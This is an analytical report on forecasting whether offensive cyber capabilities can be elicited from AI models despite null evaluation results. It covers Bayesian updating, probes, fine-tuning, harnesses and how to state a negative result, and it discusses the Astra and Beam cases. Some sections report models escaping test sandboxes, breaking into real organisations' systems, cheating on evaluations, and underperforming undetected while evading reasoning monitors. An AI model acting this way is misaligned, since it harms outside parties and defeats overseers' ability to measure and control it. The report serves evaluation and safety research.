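The gain g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 23% with 50 million, g is about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a g below 1 as a plateau. On 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models they examined still had a g above 1 at 50 million tokens.

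On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had plateaued, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked some necessary skill, so more tokens alone would probably not have helped it, though a different scaffold or fine-tuning might have. A forecaster should give much more weight to a zero from a model whose number of completed steps has stopped rising than to a zero from a model still advancing.

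Wei and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model, on challenges from a competition for secondary-school students. They used 54 challenges to develop improvements to the agent and another 36 to test them. The agent received no help from experts or stronger models. The improvements included more attempts, longer attempts and fine-tuning on the agent's own successes. The best of them raised the agent's score by more than 40% relative to the baseline and cost less than $36.

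Part of that gain arises because the baseline is the chance of success in a single attempt, while the improved agent could make several attempts and needed only one to succeed. That is realistic for an attacker who can reset the target. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget brought less improvement when the attacker had only one chance.

The study also began with an agent that solved more than half of its challenges. Fine-tuning on 33 of the agent's successful runs improved its results on the test challenges, but the invented model has no successful runs to learn from. However, the engineers have more than a thousand times the study's budget and may use outside help.

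Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had already worked with the InterCode challenges in 2024. Wei and colleagues cite that work as an example of a person reading failed attempts and revising the instructions by hand, which their automated agent did not include. People who can do this may get more from a model than any automated search within the same budget.

### Whether partial progress predicts success

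If a model never finishes the whole task, a forecaster has to rely on partial measures, most commonly the number of steps completed. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed more steps than Opus 4.6 and was the only one of the two to finish. But the step counts and completions come from the same attempts, so they do not show that steps completed at one budget predict success at a larger one.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, advanced as quickly as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A forecaster who had looked only at the first 11 steps would have expected the two models to do equally well. AISI adds that the record of steps cannot show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

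Scores on separate short tasks can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a multi-step operation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it only reached the level of the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks. Still, the result fits Irregular's observation that models can have the skills for the parts of an operation without being able to combine them.

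Researchers do not appear to have tested whether the number of subtasks a model solves, or its success with hints, predicts later success without help on cyber operations. AISI lists a related question as open, whether low-budget runs can predict performance at a high budget, and is developing methods to answer it. Until researchers test how well subtask counts and success with hints predict unaided success, these measures are more useful for finding what holds a model back than for calculating its probability of succeeding.

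In the invented case, the evaluators could divide a task into phases and start the model at the beginning of each, with all the earlier work done for it. Suppose it completes five phases with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. The product is about 4.5%, so the model would probably fail every time if it attempted the whole task only a few times. If the engineers raised the weak phase from 0.1 to 0.6, the product would rise to about 27%. Raising any one of the other phases to 1 would leave it below 7%. The evaluators should therefore ask how easily someone could improve the weak phase, by elicitation or by teaching.

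Testing a step from a clean start may overstate how well the model would do on it during a long run, because the model does not have to deal with its own earlier mistakes or remember what it did hours before. If the model passes a step from a clean start but fails it during a long run, a scaffold with better memory may be enough for it to pass. If it also fails from a clean start, it probably lacks the skill for that step or needs a different method.

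Forecasters should also treat specific and general hints differently. A hint that names the flaw in one practice system will not help with fresh tasks, but success after such a hint shows that the model can manage the remaining steps. A general hint, such as advice to read error messages before repeating a command, can go into every prompt. If the invented model solved several tasks with only general hints, the forecast should rise sharply, because the engineers could easily add the same hints to their prompts.

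A model with only some of the skills an attack needs can still be dangerous if a person or another model supplies the rest. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on the progress another had already made in a system, which saved time and money. A human attacker could also carry out the one step that a model cannot. A model's success or failure on Zero Energy does not show how much it would help such an attacker, which Help Net Security notes AISI did not measure.

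### When the test itself causes harm

Eliciting more of a model's cyber skill makes it a more capable attacker inside the evaluator's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

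Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares this incident with three that Anthropic disclosed. In those three, Anthropic's models were working on an outside company's hacking exercise and reached the systems of real organisations. The prompt said the environment was an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet. Siddik treats both companies' accounts as preliminary and concludes that evaluators must count the test environment as part of the security boundary. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

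AISI, a government evaluator, had the same problem. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the permitted scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI later described the agents' actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations.

These incidents can also make a score overstate or understate a model's skill. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some apparent successes may be false. A model could also fail the set task but show considerable skill by breaking out of the test. The evaluators in the invented case should examine what the model did outside its 30 tasks before concluding that it cannot attack anything.

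Stricter containment makes testing safer, but it can also remove the internet access and tools that a real attacker would have. If a developer stops a series of tests early for safety reasons, the forecast has to remain uncertain about the budgets that were not tested. Evaluators should strengthen containment before each increase in elicitation effort, even if every earlier result was zero, because a multi-step skill can go from no successes to frequent ones within a single increase in budget.

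## Making the forecast and stating what it supports

The evaluators in the invented case have a null result, a probe that detects security flaws and the option of fine-tuning. They still need a single probability that the three engineers, with $50,000 of computation, can get the model to solve at least 6 of 30 fresh tasks by 1 October 2027. The numbers below are invented, but a real forecast would need values for the same quantities.

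### From a prior to a probability

Suppose comparable teams have tried to elicit this skill from 20 earlier models of similar size and training, and succeeded with 6. The prior is then 30%, or odds of 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7). The evaluators should not pick 20 models that had all failed a similar test, because they would then count the null result twice.

Trials on positive controls suggest that the original procedure reveals the capability 40% of the time when a model has it. If models without the capability never succeed, the null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and the forecast falls to 20%.

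How far the probe result raises the forecast depends on the probe's false positive rate. Suppose the probe detects flaws in 90% of the models from which engineers can elicit the capability. If it also detects them in 60% of the other models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 and the forecast rises to 28%. If that 60% is instead only 10%, the ratio is 9 and the forecast rises to 70%.

The evaluators then fine-tune the model with a procedure that would reveal the capability 90% of the time if the model had it, and the model still solves nothing. This null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so the forecast drops to 4% or 19%.

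| Evidence so far | Odds (probability) if the probe fires in 60% of models without the capability | Odds (probability) if it fires in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.43 (30%) | 0.43 (30%) |
| Original null result | 0.26 (20%) | 0.26 (20%) |
| Positive probe | 0.39 (28%) | 2.31 (70%) |
| Null result after fine-tuning | 0.04 (4%) | 0.23 (19%) |

The two columns describe the same model and the same test results, and differ only in the probe's false-positive rate. The team cannot learn that rate from the model under test, however accurate the probe is on that model. The team has to run the probe on models that lack the capability, and those models should resemble the one under test. A probe that finds nothing in a tiny model with no knowledge of code might still fire on every model that programs competently, including those that lack the capability.

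Even a careful measurement of the false-positive rate leaves a wide range for the forecast. If the probe fires in 2 of 20 such models, the estimated rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The forecast after the probe's positive result could then be anywhere from 42% to 95%. The team's only evidence that those 20 models lack the capability is also that earlier attempts to elicit it failed. If some of them have it, the team will count any correct detections as false positives and underrate the probe.

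### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among models with the capability, the result of one test does not help predict the result of another. That assumption is unlikely to hold here. Suppose 100 models have the capability. The original procedure misses 60 of them, and fine-tuning misses 10. If the misses were independent, 6 models would be missed by both procedures. But if both use the same scaffold, the 10 models that fine-tuning misses may all be among the 60. In that case, 10 models are missed by both, and the combined ratio is 0.1 instead of 0.06. The final forecast rises from 4% to 6%, or from 19% to 28%, because the original null result adds no evidence beyond the null result after fine-tuning.

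The forecast could move the other way if fine-tuning tends to fail where the probe does. The probe is positive in 90 of the same 100 models. If fine-tuning fails only on the other 10, a fine-tuning failure on a model with a positive probe would rule the capability out. To find out which pattern holds, the developer should run all the tests on the same control models and count how often each combination of results occurs.

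The 90% figure is uncertain too. If it comes from 9 successes on 10 controls, the true rate could be as low as 61%. With that rate and fully overlapping null results, the forecast is 20% or 60%. A forecaster who reports 4% should also report how much the forecast would change under less favourable assumptions.

### What existing forecasting methods add

The 30% prior came from a count of earlier models. Several published methods could improve on that count, although none was designed for this question.

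One method uses fine-tuning to predict emergence, which is the point at which more capable models begin to do better than chance at a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked only with models that were still at chance when prompted. They found that fine-tuning moves the point of emergence towards weaker models, and that more training data moves it further. They describe performance as

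performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss in pre-training, which falls as models improve, and B is roughly the chance level. E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, and A sets how fast it rises. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They then set D to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt to predict when prompting alone will start to work.

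Suppose α is 1, and that models rise above chance at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 2.0 after fine-tuning on 100. The curve then predicts that models prompted with 10 examples will rise above chance at a loss of 1.9. A model with a loss of 1.95 would fail every prompted test, but would rise above chance after fine-tuning on 100 examples. This gap between prompting and fine-tuning is one form of the elicitation gap.

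Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Their best predictions of the point of emergence were within 0.1 units of loss on all four. In some cases they succeeded using only models trained with a quarter of the computation that emergence required. Their probability distribution over the point of emergence has a moderately long tail, so a single predicted value would hide the uncertainty.

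The method is meant for forecasting a developer's next model, but the developer in the invented case could adapt it by fine-tuning earlier checkpoints on different numbers of worked solutions, then estimating whether the finished model is past the point of emergence for the 660 solutions that the engineers can write in a year. Nobody appears to have tested this on long cyber tasks. The benchmarks in the study have short answers and plentiful training examples, and a fourfold increase in computation is modest.

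A second method forecasts rare behaviour. A model may behave safely in a test of a few thousand queries but respond dangerously to some of the billions it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

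This approach can provide information even when a test has no successes, because evaluators can measure a one-in-a-million probability for some outputs that the model never produces in the test. It estimates what many users could get by repeatedly sending queries like those in the test. It does not estimate what engineers could get by changing the weights or the scaffold. The probability that an intrusion requiring hundreds of commands will succeed is also much harder to estimate than the probability of a short answer.

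The remaining approach pools data from different developers. Snell and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues (2024) on "observational scaling laws", which use correlations across many model families to predict performance. A developer with only a few models of its own could use such a fit to see how models of similar general ability performed on cyber tasks. But the fit would reflect whatever elicitation the original testers used. It could also miss a model's specific weakness. GLM-5.2, for example, matched a stronger model on AISI's short tasks but fell behind on the 32-step range.

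### Registering and scoring the forecast

Forecasters should record their forecast in a dated document before the red team starts, because a forecaster who writes down a probability after the red team reports can always claim to have expected the result. The document should also specify the exact weights, the rule for counting a success and every likelihood ratio used. If publishing it would help attackers choose a model, the developer can deposit it with a regulator or auditor and publish it later.

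The document should record the probability after each step, including the last. In the invented case, the final forecast is about 2.5% without the probe and 4% or 19% with it. If forecasters record forecasts with and without the probe for many models, they can compare the average Brier scores to see whether probes improve forecasts. They should also compare their scores with the score from forecasting the 30% prior every time.

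Checking whether such forecasts are accurate takes many models. Suppose forecasters give each of 25 models a 4% chance of having the capability, and red teams then try to elicit it from all of them. If 4% is right, the red teams will succeed on three or more models about 8% of the time. If the true rate is 19%, they will do so about 88% of the time. Few developers have 25 comparable models, so developers would need to pool their results.

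If a developer pays for a red team only when it is confident of a null result, the scores will look better than they should. The developer can avoid this by randomly selecting the models to test. It can include models it decided not to release, because a red team can attack those internally.

### Lower bounds and claims of inability

Even a well-scored forecast of 4% covers only the three engineers. Developers often want to make the broader claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations cannot support this claim, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

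The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A model may also have nearly every skill it needs and pick up the rest from instructions in its prompt, so a narrow failure is hard to interpret.

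Developers who rely on a null result are arguing that the model is unable to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists this inability argument as one of three typically used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses acceptable risk. The other two are that safeguards would prevent harm and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers build safety margins into their thresholds, because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly.

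In the invented case, the dangerous level is 6 tasks in 30, or 20%. Thirty failures give an upper bound of 9.5%, so even a success rate at that bound would have to roughly double to reach the dangerous level. The Naptime scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by 14. To allow for an improvement of that size, the evaluators would need an upper bound of about 1.4%, which would take around 210 independent failures.

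Evaluators can also apply the margin to their effort, for example by putting in ten times as much as the attackers they are worried about. This is the better choice for a multi-step intrusion, because a model that scores zero may still be close to succeeding.

Both kinds of claim depend on assumptions.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The model can do at least this much | The successes were genuine, the model itself supplied the skill, and the test resembles the real activity |
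| A named actor cannot get the model past a stated level | The evaluators elicit at least as well as the actor, the dangerous activity requires the tested skill, the model did not underperform on purpose, and methods will not improve by more than the margin before the claim expires |

The assumption that the model supplied the skill can easily be false. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with handmade components around a model with 1.2 billion weights, and the pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without those components, the same model found none of the flaws when it had to crash the program, and two when it only had to cite the faulty line. The nine successes are a lower bound on what the whole pipeline can do, and an evaluator who credited them to the model would have badly overestimated the model's ability.

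For claims of inability, *Declare and Justify* focuses on the assumption that the dangerous activity requires the tested skill. If an attacker can reach the same goal by another route, a model's failure on the test is little evidence of safety. The paper considers the assumption defensible for human misuse if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. It identifies no clear way to justify the assumption for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no person would consider.

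*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes a similar distinction. For misuse, evaluators need to find only what people could elicit, so the argument could work in principle if evaluators were better at eliciting capabilities than attackers. They might be if they could fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, and attackers could not. According to the paper, current evaluations fall far short of this standard, and evaluators cannot easily judge how much a state could elicit because that information is classified.

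The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. Nobody can show that no future method will elicit a capability, but evaluators can collect strong evidence about whether a named actor could elicit it within a limited period. If the evaluators' procedure reveals the capability only 40% of the time, the sceptics are right that a null result means little, since it lowers the forecast only from 30% to 20%. A procedure that works 90% of the time provides much better evidence, as long as the controls resemble the model under test.

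### Duties in rules and company frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out duties of this kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which should minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model.

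This gives evaluators an actor to test against, which a forecast requires. But the measures the institute lists, such as extra computation, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, are all forms of effort. A developer could apply all of them and still not know how often its procedure reveals the capability in a model that has it. The Code also permits methods below the state of the art if they can conclusively rule out a risk. A null result from a weak procedure cannot do that by itself, although a model's very small size or narrow purpose might help rule the risk out.

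METR's sample safety framework (METR, 2025), which follows the structure of the Code, calls for safety margins and for defined points during development and deployment that trigger lighter or full evaluations.

Under the Code, developers have to submit a report on a model before release and update it as the risks change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, begin on 2 August 2026. Riegler and colleagues find no clear duty in the Act for someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model. This is a serious gap for null results, because a new scaffold may be enough to bring out a capability that the model's evaluations did not show.

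A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, partly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it commits to in its framework.

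All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, a company cannot use a forecast to decide whether to release a model, because a forecast of 4% may be acceptable to one company and far too high for another.

### Astra and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer can do when it no longer trusts an inability argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

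On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It tightened its security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might be.

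OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, declared that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

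For 25 days, OpenAI thus treated Astra as possibly Critical without claiming that it was. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast. If missing a Critical capability is 100 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, precautions are worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. By that standard, both 4% and 19% would justify precautions in the invented case.

The announcements leave out information that would make the decision easy to check. OpenAI gave no probability and did not say what result would have let it rule out the Critical level. Its threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the main successes it described involved browsers and one operating system, so the final decision still required judgement.

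Failures in other tests do not contradict that decision. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. An evaluator who saw only those failures might have ruled out the Critical level. OpenAI's experts needed only a few confirmed successes to establish what Astra could do at a minimum.

Claims that Astra's successors lack a capability may be harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Astra was following adversarial instructions, so this does not show that it underperforms of its own accord. Still, if a similar model showed no dangerous capability in a future evaluation, clean-looking reasoning would not be enough to rule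 out underperformance, and the result would need support from fine-tuning or other controls.

### Beam's untuned harness

Reflection AI, an American developer, released the weights of its model Beam for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's offensive cyber risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially favour attackers over defenders or expand the range of threats compared with similar open models.

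The rating rests partly on 50 challenges from Irregular. Forty test individual skills, and ten come from *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whole attack scenarios. Beam worked alone in a sandbox and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and the second-highest number of hard ones among the models compared. It failed the single expert challenge and left most of the scenarios unsolved.

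Reflection ran these tests with the public version of its own harness (its term for a scaffold), which it had not tuned for security work. It acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially and that the harness's limits might explain the failures on the scenarios. It considers that explanation unlikely because the scenarios are so long and complex, but it gives no results with a better harness to support this.

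Other evidence suggests that the harness could matter a lot. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. With the same model, success on a set of 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across public harnesses. AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, using an open model that activates 32 billion weights at a time, compared with 23.4 billion for Beam. That search ran on 192 GPUs for a week. At $4 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $130,000, which the three engineers couldn't afford but a company or government agency easily could.

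Beam's results on the easy challenges are another reason to check the harness. Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them, while Beam failed 5 of 14 despite doing relatively well on the hard ones. Capability alone would not usually produce that pattern. The cause could be refusals, chance or a problem with the harness. Reflection had trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, but Beam's cyber results do not include a refusal rate or any test after fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall an attacker could remove.

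Irregular's separate evaluation supports the rating more strongly. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the type of task, but completed no scenario from start to finish. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, so models that have the capability can complete the scenarios. These models are imperfect positive controls because they may work better than Beam with the same tools. If Irregular used ten scenarios, as Reflection did, completing none is still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

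Irregular concluded that Beam did not materially change the cyber threat "in its tested form". That qualification matters because users will have good tools for changing that form. Reflection describes Beam as suitable for fine-tuning, and it worked with partners to support fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and new harnesses.

The "Limited" rating is also comparative, so Reflection could be right that Beam adds little to the risk from existing open models even if someone later gets Beam to complete an intrusion. But the comparison assumes that the harness limited every model's performance to the same degree. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. Each release would then make the next one easier to justify.

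### How to state a negative result

A good statement of a negative result gives readers what they need to judge it. The example below concerns the invented model and assumes that the evaluators measured a 60% false-positive rate for the probe. The evaluators worked with more labour and money than the three engineers would have, which provides a margin of effort.

> The evaluators tested one set of weights, frozen on 1 June 2026, and a copy trained not to refuse. They fine-tuned both on 600 worked solutions and used a scaffold built for security work. Each version made 20 attempts at each of 30 fresh tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Neither solved any task. Ten experienced security engineers spent four months on this work and used $100,000 of computation. The same procedure revealed the capability in 9 of 10 positive controls. The evaluators checked the transcripts for refusals,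 broken tools and runs cut short, and repeated every affected run. They estimate a 6% probability that three experienced engineers with $50,000 of computation could get this model to solve at least 6 of 30 such tasks by 1 October 2027. Because they used only ten controls, the probability could be as high as 20%. This estimate does not cover better-resourced actors, other kinds of task or later versions of the model. This statement expires on 1 April 2027, or earlier if anyone elicits the capability from a comparable model or a new public method substantially improves the scores of the controls.

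The statement gives the controls' success rate, so a reader who doubts that the controls resemble the model can replace the 90% with a lower figure and recalculate. It does not claim that the model is incapable of an intrusion, which the tests could not establish. A reader worried about a government agency can see that the statement does not cover one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The expiry date matters in practice only if the developer can still act on it. With a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's servers, the developer can respond to a retest in April 2027 by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The evaluators therefore need to forecast only as far as the next test, plus the time the developer needs to respond.

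This advantage depends on keeping the weights secure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. In a statement about a hosted model, evaluators should therefore specify which attackers the model's security is meant to stop. They should assume that anyone able to steal the weights can also fine-tune the model, and that the developer cannot withdraw the stolen copy.

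Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can use a retest only to warn defenders, because even a recall ordered by the Commission would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The forecast has to cover the whole period in which the model could be useful to attackers. If the engineers' chance of success were 6% in each of five years, and independent from year to year, their chance of succeeding at least once would be about 27%, and better methods could raise it.

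By the fifth year, however, attackers may have newer and far more capable open models, in which case eliciting the skill from the old one would add little danger. This argument about harm is reasonable, but it depends on what other developers release, which evaluators cannot establish by testing the old model.

A developer that plans to publish weights can reduce the uncertainty by hosting the model first. Several months of hosted use would give red teams time to try new scaffolds and fine-tuning methods while the developer could still respond. If the forecast rose during that period, the developer could keep the weights private.
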